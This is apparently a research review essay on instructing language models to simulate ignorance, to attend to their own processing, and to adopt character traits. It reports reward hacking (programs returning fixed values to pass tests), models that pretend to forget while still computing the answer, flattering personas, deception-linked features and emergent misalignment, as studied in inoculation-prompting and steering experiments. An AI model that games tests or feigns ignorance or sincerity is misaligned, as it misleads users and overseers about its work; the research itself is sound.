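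Reasoning didn't reliably reduce leaks in the open models. It lowered leaks of speech the character hadn't heard by 8.5 points on average, almost entirely because of Qwen3.8-27B, and had no clear effect on leaks of speech in a language the character didn't know. In one example, a model's reasoning included the fact that two people were gossiping in a language the character didn't understand, but its reply still revealed where the wallet was.

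### Customers who have never heard of the product

A model simulating a customer can follow an instruction not to know a product when asked about it directly, but not when rating it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, told models to answer as a person who knew little about a subject and had never heard of a particular item. They then asked directly whether the person knew the item. Two models each answered 96 such questions about real items and never claimed to know one.

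Ratings are harder to check, because there is no correct rating for a supplement that someone has never heard of. The researchers paired each real item with an invented one that had a similar-looking name. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a source of fibre, with "Psyllyer humb". They generated 1,158 candidate names and discarded 697 because at least one model in the study claimed to recognise them. The same simulated person rated both items from 1 to 7. If the instruction worked and the names were equally plausible, both items should get the same rating on average.

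Real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their twins (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.41). Across the five models, the gap ranged from 0.19 in GPT-5.6 Luna to 0.41 in Gemini 3.5 Flash, and 72 of the 88 items scored above their twins. The effect is small on a scale where simulated experts rated good items at least 2.8 points above bad ones, but a company comparing two products might well base a decision on a difference of a third of a point.

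For real items with a bad record, the average difference was close to zero, but it combined two opposite effects, so it doesn't show that nothing leaked. Household chemicals and food additives, whose questions were fairly directly about the documented harm, scored 0.36 below their twins, while companies and civic organisations, whose questions were not, scored 0.44 above theirs. Lee and colleagues noticed this split only after seeing the average, so it needs confirmation. It fits the idea that a model uses information about a hazard when the question is about safety, and otherwise favours familiar names.

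The main weakness is that a real name may sound more plausible than its made-up twin. A person who had never heard of either product might still prefer psyllium husk, because "husk" is a word and "humb" isn't. The study had no human participants, so we don't know how much of the 0.32 such a person would also produce. That can't easily explain why hazardous chemicals score lower than their twins, though some real names may also sound more dangerous. The leak is therefore likely, but its size is uncertain.

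### Pupils who get too much right

To simulate a ten-year-old pupil convincingly, a model has to miss the questions that ten-year-olds find hard, for the reasons they find them hard. Deliberately answering a certain share of questions wrongly isn't enough.

Models told to play a pupil usually do much too well. *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) compares six models with real American fifth-graders, who answered 69% of the questions correctly. The models got between 96% and 99% right, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored highest, which put it furthest from the children. The models were given a general role but not told what the pupil knew. *The Imperfect Learner* (2025) describes a more specific test, in which the prompt marked a piece of knowledge as unknown to the pupil and the questions were designed to elicit it. The small model Qwen3-8B revealed it in 51 of 100 cases, but stronger models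 apparently did better.

*Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses programs in which a real pupil learns by teaching a simulated beginner. If the beginner knows too much, the real pupil may stop explaining and checking, and accept its answers instead.

### Is the instruction impossible to follow?

*Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) states that models can't genuinely "unknow" what they have learned. An instruction can't remove knowledge, but a model can still behave as though it lacked it. GPT-6 Sol had the Spanish sentence in its prompt and could translate it, but almost never let the character use it. Since at least one model can follow this kind of instruction, the open models' failures look like a lack of skill or suitable training.

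This success is limited in scope, however. Someone who didn't understand a conversation has an obvious answer to give, and the model only has to choose it. In a forecast or a rating, the model has to estimate the number it would have given without the knowledge. It may not be able to tell how much that knowledge has shifted its estimate, and neither it nor the user has a known answer to check against. Models from OpenAI and Google did almost perfectly in the role-play test, while slightly older models from both companies let their knowledge affect their ratings. The difference in models may explain some of that contrast, but the two tasks also differ in difficulty.

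Better training could still improve forecasts and ratings made under simulated ignorance. For instance, developers could train a model to match the answers of an otherwise similar model that had never seen the information. These studies don't show whether training could make simulated ignorance good enough to replace real ignorance.

### A model that said "forgot"

In an earlier study, *Answer When Needed, Forget When Not*, Takashiro, Kojima and colleagues (2024) trained models to claim ignorance on request and then examined how the models did it. They put special markers around a word in the prompt, such as "Paris", and trained Mistral-7B and two sizes of Llama 2 to answer "forgot" when that word was the answer to a question, and to answer normally otherwise. On questions of the kind used in training, the smaller Llama 2 said "forgot" in 85% of the cases where it should have, and answered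 80% of the other questions correctly. On general world facts, the figures were 92% and 43%, so it said "forgot" too readily.

Without this training, instructions to forget scored zero. But the researchers counted only the word "forgot" as a success, and the instruction shown in the study didn't tell the model to use that word. A model that replied "I can't answer that" would also have scored zero.

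Takashiro and colleagues then looked at what the trained models would have output at each layer if that layer had been the last. When Llama 2 had to forget Paris and the question asked where to find the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" was the leading candidate in the middle layers, and "forgot" replaced it only at the final layer. They conclude that the models only pretend to forget. On average, though, the hidden answer was the leading candidate in only a minority of layers.

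Some such process is hard to avoid in this task, because the question about the Eiffel Tower doesn't mention Paris. The model has to work out that the answer is Paris before it can tell that it should have forgotten Paris. Concepts that a model must not mention can also stay active inside it. This does no harm if the user only wants the model to keep quiet, but working out the answer first spoils a forecasting test, which requires the model to make its forecast without knowing the answer.

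### Leaving the information out

If the knowledge is in the prompt, whoever writes the prompt can remove it. Zhang had a program replace each event the character couldn't perceive with what the character could still observe, such as "Alex appears to put something away." Leaks in the eleven open models fell from 61 points to zero, and the models used permitted information as often as before. Deleting the whole event also stopped the leaks in the four models Zhang tested this way, but then only 32% of the character's replies mentioned that Alex had done anything.

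This method needs a record of who can perceive what. If there isn't one, the model can first list what the character perceives and then answer from that list, which reduced leaks by 65% on average. Some models left the secret out of their lists and then leaked almost nothing. Others included it, so a developer has to check the lists as well as the replies.

Forecasters can't delete an election result from a model's parameters, but they can ask about events that happened after the model's release. Paleka and colleagues recommend using the release date as the limit because a model may know about events after its stated cutoff. It can't know about events after its release unless the developer updates the model or its prompt, or the model can search the web. They found that later knowledge affects search results even when the search is restricted to older pages. A search for "wuhan" limited to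 pages from before December 2018 prominently featured the city's virology institute, which became famous only during the pandemic.

Even the choice of question can give the answer away. Suppose a researcher in 2025 tests a model on a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so a model that knew the date of the test could infer that the answer was "no", because a "yes" couldn't have been known yet. Researchers can avoid this by using only questions that would be settled by the time of the test, whatever the answer.

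### Models that never learned it

Developers can also train a model only on text from before a certain date. He, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained a series of chat models this way, with different cutoffs, for research on financial and other predictions in *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*. They describe the accuracy of the models' forecasts as a cautious lower bound on how much anyone could have predicted. The models may forecast less well than the best current ones, but their correct forecasts don't come from outcomes in their training data.

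Models trained only on text from before a cutoff date are weaker. A developer has to train a separate model for every date, and earlier dates leave less text to learn from. *DatedGPT* (2026), which describes models with yearly cutoffs, compares them with others that mostly have between 1 and 2 billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies offer to the public.

The dates on the training text also have to be right. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes the difficulty of collecting text for a model whose knowledge should end before the First World War. An earlier model, trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875, still produced the phrase "Digitized by Google", because the scanned books contained it.

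Simulating a pupil requires removing a skill, such as adding fractions, that isn't tied to a date. *Simulating Novice Students* therefore proposes machine unlearning, which changes a trained model's parameters to remove particular knowledge, followed by relearning as the pupil makes progress. Li and colleagues leave open whether, for forecasting, unlearning would work better than instructions. Major events would be especially hard to remove, because an election result also affects what a model has read about later laws, appointments and court cases.

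### A second model as a filter

Another approach leaves the first model's knowledge alone and has a second model check its answers. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, combine a base model, which writes several possible replies, with an instruction-tuned model that selects one. If U is the set of replies to a conversation c, and s(u, c) is the second model's score for reply u, the program returns

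û = argmax s(u, c), for u in U

Kang and colleagues use the second model to pick the reply that best fits the conversation. It can't rewrite replies, so the chosen replies keep the variety of the base model's language. A developer could also tell the second model to reject replies that depend on something the simulated person couldn't know.

Zhang's results give some reason to think this would work for role-play. Most of the open models could correctly identify what a character perceived but ignored it when speaking as the character. Only checking a reply against the character's knowledge is easier for a model than having to write the reply as well. But if all the replies contain the secret, the program has to generate more or return none.

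The filter would help much less with forecasts. It can reject a reply that mentions the mirror in the warehouse, but it can't detect that a forecast of 80% would have been 60% without the leak.

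## Told to attend to its own processing

When a user tells a language model to focus on its own focusing and describe what it finds, the user can't easily check the answer, because the model could write a convincing description without attending to anything. The instruction is self-referential, like the sentence "This sentence has five words", but that sentence is about words on the page, which the user can count, while the instruction is about whatever goes on inside the model.

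### Sentences about themselves

Anyone completing "The penultimate word in this sentence is" has to account for the word they are about to add. The penultimate word is "sentence" before they add it and "is" afterwards. *I am a Strange Dataset* (Thrush, Moore and colleagues, 2024) contains 200 such beginnings, each with a right ending and a wrong one that would be true if the sentence stopped before the ending. The paper tests whether models give the right ending a higher probability and whether they can tell if a completed sentence is true.

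On both tasks, open models with up to 70 billion parameters scored little better than the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4, which the researchers could test only on completed sentences, scored between 59% and 66%, depending on the prompt and the scoring. People recruited online scored 89% to 93%.

Most models scored close to chance even when the self-reference was removed, so it wasn't the main difficulty. In this control, the researchers replaced "this sentence" with "the following sentence" and put the original sentence after it, so that the model had to judge the same facts about a different sentence. GPT-4 did between 1 and 12 points better than on the originals, but only the largest gain was clearly more than random variation. In both versions, GPT-4 accepted one sentence's claim that all its words were repeated, although the last two were not.

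These scores are from January 2024 and are weak evidence about the models of 2026. The task is possible in principle because the whole sentence is in the prompt when the model judges it, and a model with a reasoning trace can copy out the sentence and number the words.

### Focusing on focus

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told seven models to attend to their own attention. In their prompt, they announced a "self-referential feedback loop" and told the model to focus on focus itself, stay with the present state, avoid "abstract, third-person explanations" and keep feeding its output back into its input. After the model wrote a continuation, they asked what, if anything, was "the direct subjective experience" in the current state of the interaction. Another model read only this question and the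 answer, and judged whether the answer reported an experience.

For comparison, they had the models write a history of the Roman Empire, or generate ideas about consciousness, before asking them the same question. In a third control, they asked the question with nothing before it. The table shows how often each model reported an experience in 50 trials.

| Model | Question alone | Roman history | Ideas about consciousness | Focus prompt |
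|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Opus | 100% | 82% | 22% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |

Claude 4 Opus reported experience even without the focus prompt. Berg and colleagues suggest that mentioning consciousness triggers its trained disclaimer, which would explain why it reported experience least often after writing about consciousness. But the judge may also have been lenient. It classified all 50 of the model's answers to the question alone as reports of experience, yet the study's excerpts from those trials are uncertain (for example, "I cannot identify a clear subjective experience").

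The ban on abstract explanations is a bigger problem. A typical denial, such as "As an AI, I do not have subjective experience", is an abstract explanation, and the focus prompt is the only one of the four conditions that forbids it. A model that is still obeying the prompt when it is asked the question has to answer by describing the present moment. The researchers also tried four other wordings of the prompt and got consistently high rates, but all of them contain a similar ban. A better control would keep the ban and change the object of focus, for instance by telling the model to focus on a candle flame without explaining anything.

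A language model receives its own output as input whatever it is writing about, so asking it to create a feedback loop adds less than it seems to. Berg and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt doesn't change this mechanism, and that they haven't shown that the prompt produces the recurrent processing some theories of consciousness require.

### Features linked to deception

The models might have been role-playing. To test this, Berg and colleagues studied Llama 3.3 70B with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into many features. Each feature has a label describing the kind of text in which it is active. The researchers strengthened or weakened several features with labels about deception and role-play, and asked the model whether it was conscious. After the focus prompt, its answer was yes in 96% of trials with these features weakened and in 16% with them strengthened.

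If role-play produced the claims, strengthening role-play should have made them more common. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that the denials, rather than the claims, may be role-play. Weakening the features didn't make the model more willing to write violent or sexual text, so the intervention hadn't simply undone the model's training. It also didn't produce any claims of experience after the control prompts.

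The researchers also ran the model on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. It answered 44% of the questions truthfully when they weakened the features and 20% when they strengthened them. They take this as a sign that the features govern honesty in general. But comparing the two interventions doesn't show that weakening the features made the model more honest than usual, because strengthening them may have caused most of the difference.

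The labels may also mislead. With the features strengthened, one answer described the model as "a machine designed to maintain the illusion of awareness". This is a denial of awareness, but it is also about pretence, and features that are active in text about deception might produce such sentences whatever the model represents as true.

### Adjectives and paradoxes

Berg and colleagues next asked the models to describe their current state in five adjectives. The average similarity between answers was 0.657 after the focus prompt, 0.628 after the Roman history, 0.603 with no earlier task and 0.587 after the ideas about consciousness. The researchers consider this convergence hard to explain as role-play, because different companies trained the models. But the margin over the Roman history is small, and a simpler explanation is that the models borrowed words from the focus prompt. Their adjectives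 included "present" and "disciplined", which both appear in the prompt, and "focused", which appears there as "focus".

In the last experiment, the models worked on 50 impossible tasks, such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3 while confirming that this is false. They then had to reflect on any internal sense of conflict. A judge scored the reflections from 1 to 5 on how much they described a felt state in the first person. Scores were higher after the focus prompt than in any control, which the researchers take as evidence that the state carried over to a new task.

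The focus prompt was still in the conversation, and the kind of abstract commentary it forbids received the lowest score. GPT-4.1's line "the focus cycles between the contradictory attributes" sounds like a model still doing the first exercise. Camassa and Shiller's experiments showed that models tend strongly to continue the pattern of their earlier replies. Deleting the prompt before the paradoxes wouldn't resolve this, because a model retains nothing from text no longer in its context.

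### Do models believe their denials?

In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) looked for signs that models which deny experience are lying. They asked open models 51 general questions such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", and the same questions about humans and about language models in general. They then used probes on the model's internal activity to estimate whether it treated "yes" as the true answer, regardless of what it was about to say.

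A probe trained on ordinary questions might only learn to predict the model's next word. The researchers therefore included training examples in which they told the model to always answer "yes" or always answer "no". They also added questions that models have a reason to answer falsely, such as whether they know how to assemble firearms. The best probe passed a test on new questions of this sort. When Qwen3-32B denied knowing about subjects such as fraud, the probe gave a probability close to 1 that the true answer was "yes".

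On the questions about experience, Qwen gave "yes" an average probability of 0.12 for itself and 0.97 for humans. The probe's figures were 0.07 and 0.98. When the researchers made the model say "yes" to everything, the probe's figure for the model itself stayed below 0.25. By this measure, the denials are sincere. The main results were similar in Llama and GPT-OSS models. Two other types of probe gave less consistent results, but they were less accurate on questions with known answers. Kaiser and Enderby add that a sincere denial can still be wrong, since a model may lack accurate knowledge of itself.

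They also repeated the questions after Berg and colleagues' focus prompt. The table shows the average probability of "yes" before and after it.

| Claim in the question | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 70B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has experiences | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.22 → 0.45 | 0.09 → 0.16 |
| The model does not have experiences | 0.68 → 0.31 | 0.82 → 0.47 | 0.81 → 0.29 |
| Humans have experiences | 0.96 → 0.68 | 0.96 → 0.62 | 0.87 → 0.85 |

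Kaiser and Enderby attribute the rise in the first row largely to a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states. That explanation fits GPT-OSS-20B, but not Llama. The standard deviation of Llama's answers fell from 0.31 to 0.17 as their average rose, so most of them must have moved towards the middle. Qwen's and Llama's answers also expressed much less confidence that humans have experiences. The prompt therefore probably confused the models more than it changed their view of themselves. Kaiser and Enderby found many incoherent passages in Qwen's reasoning after the prompt.

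This experiment repeated the earlier one with some changes. It used different models, which could answer only "yes" or "no". Each model also wrote a single continuation of the focus prompt, which the researchers reused for every question.

### Repeating the instruction

Those three continuations show that models can interpret the same words differently. Qwen planned to generate content on the theme and wrote "Focus sharpens inwardly", then a bracketed note that the loop continues. Llama wrote "Focus on the present state" over and over.

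GPT-OSS-20B wrote in its reasoning that it couldn't feed its output back into its input but could simulate a loop by repeating the same content, and that it wasn't allowed to explain anything. It then wrote that repeating the user's message "might satisfy" the request, and its whole reply was a copy of the prompt. This is a sensible way to follow an instruction to turn output into input, and it doesn't involve describing an inner state. A researcher who saw only the answers to later questions wouldn't know that the model had done the exercise by copying a paragraph.

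### The chat template

What a model says about itself also depends on formatting that users don't see. A chat program wraps each message in a chat template, a set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. In *As a Language Model*, Maczan (2026) gave eight small instruction-tuned models the same ten prompts about themselves, with and without the template. A judging model counted disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and statements that express a felt self, such as "I feel".

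Without the template, the share of replies containing a disclaimer fell from 53% to 36%, and the share expressing a felt self rose from 1% to 15%. Every model shifted in the same direction. When asked what it feels like to be itself, Gemma 2 9B denied having feelings with the template, but wrote of "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me" without it.

In three of the models, Maczan found a direction in the internal activity that separates replies with disclaimers from replies without them. Pushing the activity along this direction raised the rate of disclaimers by 21 percentage points on average, and pushing it the other way lowered the rate by 16. Without the template, adding the direction restored the rate to at least the level the template produces. The evidence is less clear in Qwen, where a control push of the same size in a random direction lowered the rate by 25 points.

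The template can't explain the differences between Berg and colleagues' conditions, since presumably they all used one. But Maczan's results make it hard to treat either kind of answer as the model's real view. The base models expressed a felt self in only 5.5% of replies, so it isn't simply what remains when a model hasn't been trained to deny it. Reducing disclaimers in the tuned models also did little to make them express one.

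### State, familiar text or performance

Berg and colleagues conclude that the reports reflect either some form of experience or a sophisticated simulation of it, and they don't claim that any model is conscious. AE Studio, where they work, also lists imitation of training data as a possibility. A narrower question, apart from consciousness, is what the focus prompt does to a model.

Telling a model to attend to its own processing may put it into a state in which it does so. The model's reports would support this claim only if they matched something measurable in its activity. The idea isn't far-fetched, since the aquarium experiments showed that models have some control over their internal activity when asked.

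Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, reports such a match. The prompt asks for 1,000 numbered observations of the model's own processing in a single reply, with invented words for whatever it finds. In 50 runs of Llama 3.1 70B, the more the model used words like "loop", the more steadily the strength of its activity carried over from one token to the next, with a correlation of 0.44. When the model wrote about things like roller coasters, the correlation was 0.05. But a list of 1,000 observations easily becomes repetitive, which could make the activity steadier and also lead the model to write "loop", because it can read its earlier text. Equally repetitive text on another subject would be a fairer comparison.

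If the reports described one definite state, they should also agree from one trial to the next. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, gave Gemini the focus prompt and then asked about its experience, 30 times per question in fresh conversations. They reduced each answer to its main claim and measured how much these claims differed, with 0 meaning no difference. The average was 0.34 for experience, 0.19 for philosophical questions such as whether free will exists, and 0.11 for questions with a checkable answer. This is weak evidence against a single stable state, since a real state could also vary. Only the questions about experience followed the focus prompt, so the study can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the subject.

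A second explanation is that the prompt cues a familiar kind of text. "Focus on focus" and "stay with the present" sound like a guided meditation, and people usually write a calm description of awareness after such instructions. This explanation predicts that models from different companies would use similar words and carry the style over into the next task, and they did. It also explains why generating ideas about consciousness had so little effect, because that request calls for an essay. It predicts, too, that a base model would continue the focus prompt in the same style, and that the candle prompt would also produce reports of experience. Berg and colleagues recognise that they would need base models to separate the effects of training from the effects of the prompt.

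The model may instead have taken the prompt as a request for a performance. A model that did so might plan the display in its reasoning, roughly as GPT-OSS-20B did when it looked for an output that would pass as a loop. But in the steering experiment, strengthening role-play made Llama 3.3's claims rarer, which is evidence against deliberate pretence in that model. Berg and colleagues thought that weakening the deception features had stopped the model from lying, while Kaiser and Enderby suggest that it changed what the model believed about itself. Using their probes during the steering would test this.

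Berg and colleagues point out that a model could imitate human descriptions of experience without representing this as role-play, in which case the features for deception would play no part. The steering experiment therefore fits better with the model producing a familiar kind of text than with it putting on a performance. The familiar-text explanation also accounts for most of the other results without assuming that the model observes itself, but it doesn't explain why changing the deception features had such a large effect.

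### Reports that can be checked

Nobody can check the descriptions these prompts produce against the facts. Lindsey, who ran the aquarium experiments, also put a known concept into a model's activity and asked whether the model noticed anything unusual, a question whose answer can be checked. According to Balani and Panda, later studies of other models found that this ability is real but partial and inconsistent.

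Developers can also train this ability without asking the model to look inward. Berg and colleagues cite work by Plunkett and colleagues, who found that models can state how much weight they gave to different factors in a decision, and that training on such questions makes their answers more accurate. This training works because researchers can measure the weights from the model's choices. They have no such measurement for experience, so developers can't train a model on correct answers about it. Kaiser and Enderby propose testing whether training a model on the checkable questions also changes its answers about sentience.

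## Told to have a trait of character

A company that wants a friendly chatbot might write "You are warm, curious and sincere" in its system prompt, the instructions a developer places before every conversation. The model may then praise every question. Sincerity, curiosity and warmth resemble Elster's by-product states, because asking for them tends to produce a display of them. A guest told to take an interest in the host's stamp collection can ask about the stamps, but the questions aren't evidence of interest.

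Sometimes a chatbot only needs to display a trait, as when it greets a museum's visitors cheerfully. But someone who asks a chatbot whether their novel is ready for publishers needs a sincere verdict, and adding "to be honest" to a flattering one doesn't help.

### Traits and tone

It is debatable whether a model has motives, so it makes sense to define its traits by what it does. A sincere model would tell the novelist that the middle chapters drag. It would repeat this if the novelist objected without giving a reason, and it would be just as frank after forty friendly messages. It would do this without a prompt telling it to be sincere, and it would be equally frank about a business plan or a tax return.

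Tone is only the way a reply is worded, so neither curtness nor effusiveness shows whether a reply is sincere. A model can also sound curious by writing "Fascinating!" without asking the one question whose answer would change its advice.

Tone is easy to offer as a setting. In December 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users set warmth and enthusiasm to "More", "Less" or "Default", in the same menu as the settings for emoji and lists (Çıtak, 2025, *OpenAI gives users a mixing board for AI personality*). A similar control for sincerity would be odd, since few users would knowingly choose less of it.

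### Prompting, steering and training

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) compared three ways of giving a model a character. They used three small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and malicious ones. For each persona they wrote about ten first-person statements. The humorous one, for instance, is "not afraid to gently tease".

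The simplest way is to put these statements in the system prompt and tell the model to embody them.

Steering changes the model's internal activity while it writes. Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed a version of this in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it. A persona vector resembles Lindsey's concept vector for aquariums, but it comes from comparing responses that show a trait with responses that don't. Adding a multiple of the vector to the model's activity strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Developers can also use the vector to monitor how strongly the trait is present. Maiya and colleagues instead derived their vectors from the model's replies to "please talk about anything" with and without the persona prompt.

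Their training has two stages. In the first, a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, receives the statements as a system prompt and answers questions in character, while the small model answers the same questions without the statements. The researchers then train the small model to prefer the larger model's answers, leaving the system prompt out of the training examples. In the second stage, the small model writes 10,000 texts about its own character. In one of these, a nonchalant Llama wrote that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The small model also holds 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, and the researchers train it on both the texts and the conversations.

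### Told to drop the persona

To see which personas were superficial, Maiya and colleagues gave each model 500 requests and added an instruction to drop the persona, such as "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." They used eight such instructions and trained a classifier to recognise which persona a reply came from.

Models prompted to adopt a persona often went back to acting as the usual helpful assistant. Steered personas persisted much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained personas were the easiest to recognise on average. The scores are averages over all 11 personas, so they don't show whether warmth persists better than sarcasm.

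The meaning of the eight instructions also depends on whether the model was prompted or trained to have the persona. One instruction tells the model to ignore earlier instructions about style and answer as it normally would. A prompted model obeys by dropping the persona, but a trained model has no such instructions to ignore and may normally answer in the persona, so it may be obeying when it stays in character. Another instruction, "Try VERY HARD to respond NEUTRALLY", can't be read this way, and a trained model that stays sarcastic has failed to follow it. Averaging over the eight therefore combines a change in the model's default behaviour, which the researchers wanted to detect, with a failure to follow instructions.

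Steering may also have done badly in Qwen because its strength is hard to set. The researchers tuned it by hand to 0.7 for Llama, 4 for Qwen and 525 for Gemma.

In another test, the original model answered a question in its ordinary style, and the trained model then replied to "Tell me more". This makes the persona somewhat harder to maintain, since models tend to continue the style of earlier replies. The table gives the classifier's F1 score for the second reply, where 1 would mean it identified every persona correctly. The last two columns show how often a judging model rated a trained model's replies as more coherent than prompted or steered ones.

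| Model | Second reply, first stage only | Second reply, both stages | More coherent than prompting | More coherent than steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 89% | 78% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 93% | 94% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 57% | 82% |

The second stage clearly helps a persona survive an out-of-character reply, but the test covered only two turns, and the researchers didn't run it on prompted or steered models. The coherence figures also deserve some caution because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had written the answers that the trained models learned to imitate.

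### Did the training change more than tone?

Maiya and colleagues say their training changed the manner of replies more than their content. When a user asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama declined to help. The caring version gently suggested healthier approaches and the sarcastic version joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger, but neither told the user where to buy them. A classifier that reads single replies is a fair test of sarcasm, which is mostly a matter of tone, but a poor test of sincerity, because a flattering reply and a frank one can sound equally friendly.

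The "flourishing" persona is supposed to tell hard truths. After Qwen was trained on this persona, its score on TruthfulQA, the test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7% to 47.9%. Llama's score fell by 3 points and Gemma's barely changed. A model can be sincere and still repeat a misconception, but these results give no sign that a candid persona makes a model's answers more accurate.

Another experiment suggests that the training affected more than the behaviour described in the statements it started from. The researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing its choice, and had a judge infer the choice from the reply. They repeated this with about 150 traits to rank each model's preferences. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training for the loving persona.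 The models also chose traits opposed to the persona less often, although the statements describe only the behaviour that the researchers wanted.

This method sensibly avoids asking models to describe themselves. Maiya and colleagues cite work by Han and colleagues, who found that prompting a model with a persona changes its self-reports more than its behaviour. A prompted model can therefore call itself curious without acting more curious.

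### Asking for a trait in order to prevent it

Training can also produce unwanted traits. Developers often fine-tune a finished model (train it further on a smaller set of examples), and those examples may teach a bad habit along with a useful skill. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) propose countering this by asking the model for the bad habit during the training.

A demonstration of this method uses maths questions whose answers are correct but written in Spanish and in capital letters. Suppose a developer wants the model to learn the capitals but not the Spanish. The developer leaves the questions and answers unchanged, adds the system prompt "You always speak in Spanish" to each example, fine-tunes the model as usual, and then removes the prompt. GPT-4.1 trained this way answered ordinary questions in English and often in capitals. When the training prompt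 was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish and almost never used capitals. When trained without either prompt, it learned both habits.

The method also reduces a more worrying side effect called emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code without warning the user, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations, for instance by giving dangerous medical advice. Adding "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples greatly reduced this. Training on harmless but unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos, also causes some misalignment, and the same prompt worked there too. The prompt limited the spread of bad behaviour to other conversations, but the inoculated models still wrote insecure code.

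Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, tested four unwanted habits in models that were also learning a useful skill. One was reward hacking, or scoring well on a test without doing the task. Their training examples were programs that returned a fixed value, which passed the visible test but would fail any other. When they asked for such programs in the training prompts, Qwen-2-7B learned to write more correct programs and fewer hacks than without inoculation. With two of the four prompts, it did better than before training, although every example was a hack. This was probably because it still learned Python and how to follow requests from the examples.

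The other three habits were agreeing with users' wrong answers, writing abusive replies, and rating restaurant reviews higher whenever they mentioned ambiance. Most inoculation prompts that described a habit reduced it.

The researchers also tried training the model normally and then telling it to behave well. Inoculation, or asking for the bad behaviour during training, worked better in all four settings. For example, the best of seven instructions to behave well only slightly reduced the model's agreement with wrong answers.

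Both papers used examples that someone else had written. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported on inoculation in reinforcement learning, where a model makes its own attempts at a task and the training reinforces the successful ones. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that inoculation also substantially reduced emergent misalignment in this setting, and that Anthropic has used it in training its production models.

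### Why it might work

Tan and colleagues suggest that the inoculation prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change. This explanation doesn't involve spontaneity, though inoculation may seem similar to how some therapists tell a patient to produce a symptom on purpose.

Fine-tuning raises the score z of each token in the example answers. If the model already gives a token the probability p, the usual training loss is −ln p, and it pushes the token's score upwards with a strength of

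−∂(−ln p) / ∂z = 1 − p

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a probability of 0.01 to the Spanish word that begins an answer. The push is then 0.99. With "You always speak in Spanish" in the prompt, the probability might rise to 0.95, which reduces the push to 0.05. The capitals still have a low probability, so the model continues to learn them.

If this is right, a prompt should work only if it makes the trait more likely. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt about insecure code prevented emergent misalignment, while a similarly worded one that didn't mention flaws in the code had no such effect. They also taught a model that "Bob" speaks Spanish and that "Alice" writes in capitals. "You are Bob" then worked about as well as asking for Spanish, but "You are Alice" was clearly weaker.

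Wichers and colleagues compared how strongly each prompt brought out the habit before training with how well it prevented the habit afterwards. The correlations were 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, which is harder to explain, the prompts worked well as inoculation even though none of them made Qwen-2-7B write a single hack before fine-tuning. Wichers and colleagues point out that this was a base model, which may have learned to follow instructions early in the fine-tuning. Alternatively, the prompts may have made hacks more probable without making them the most likely answer.

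### What inoculation costs

The prompt sometimes weakens the wanted skill. Asking for Spanish made GPT-4.1 learn the capitals less well, though this didn't happen in a smaller Qwen model. Most of the prompts that reduced agreement with wrong answers also slightly lowered the model's accuracy on the maths it was learning.

The wording can matter a great deal. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well but became much less effective when they replaced "Behave" with "Respond". They also report preliminary signs that the protection weakens as training continues. A developer also has to know about the bad habit beforehand to name it.

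A model that has practised bad behaviour on request may also become more willing to behave badly when asked. This happened in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. One of them, a version of Qwen 2.5, also became more likely to comply with other kinds of harmful requests. The researchers suggest adding examples in which the model refuses.

### When the trait comes back

Dubiński and colleagues looked for prompts that bring an inoculated trait back. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. The model trained without inoculation gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies when the question used the same unusual format as the 90 examples.

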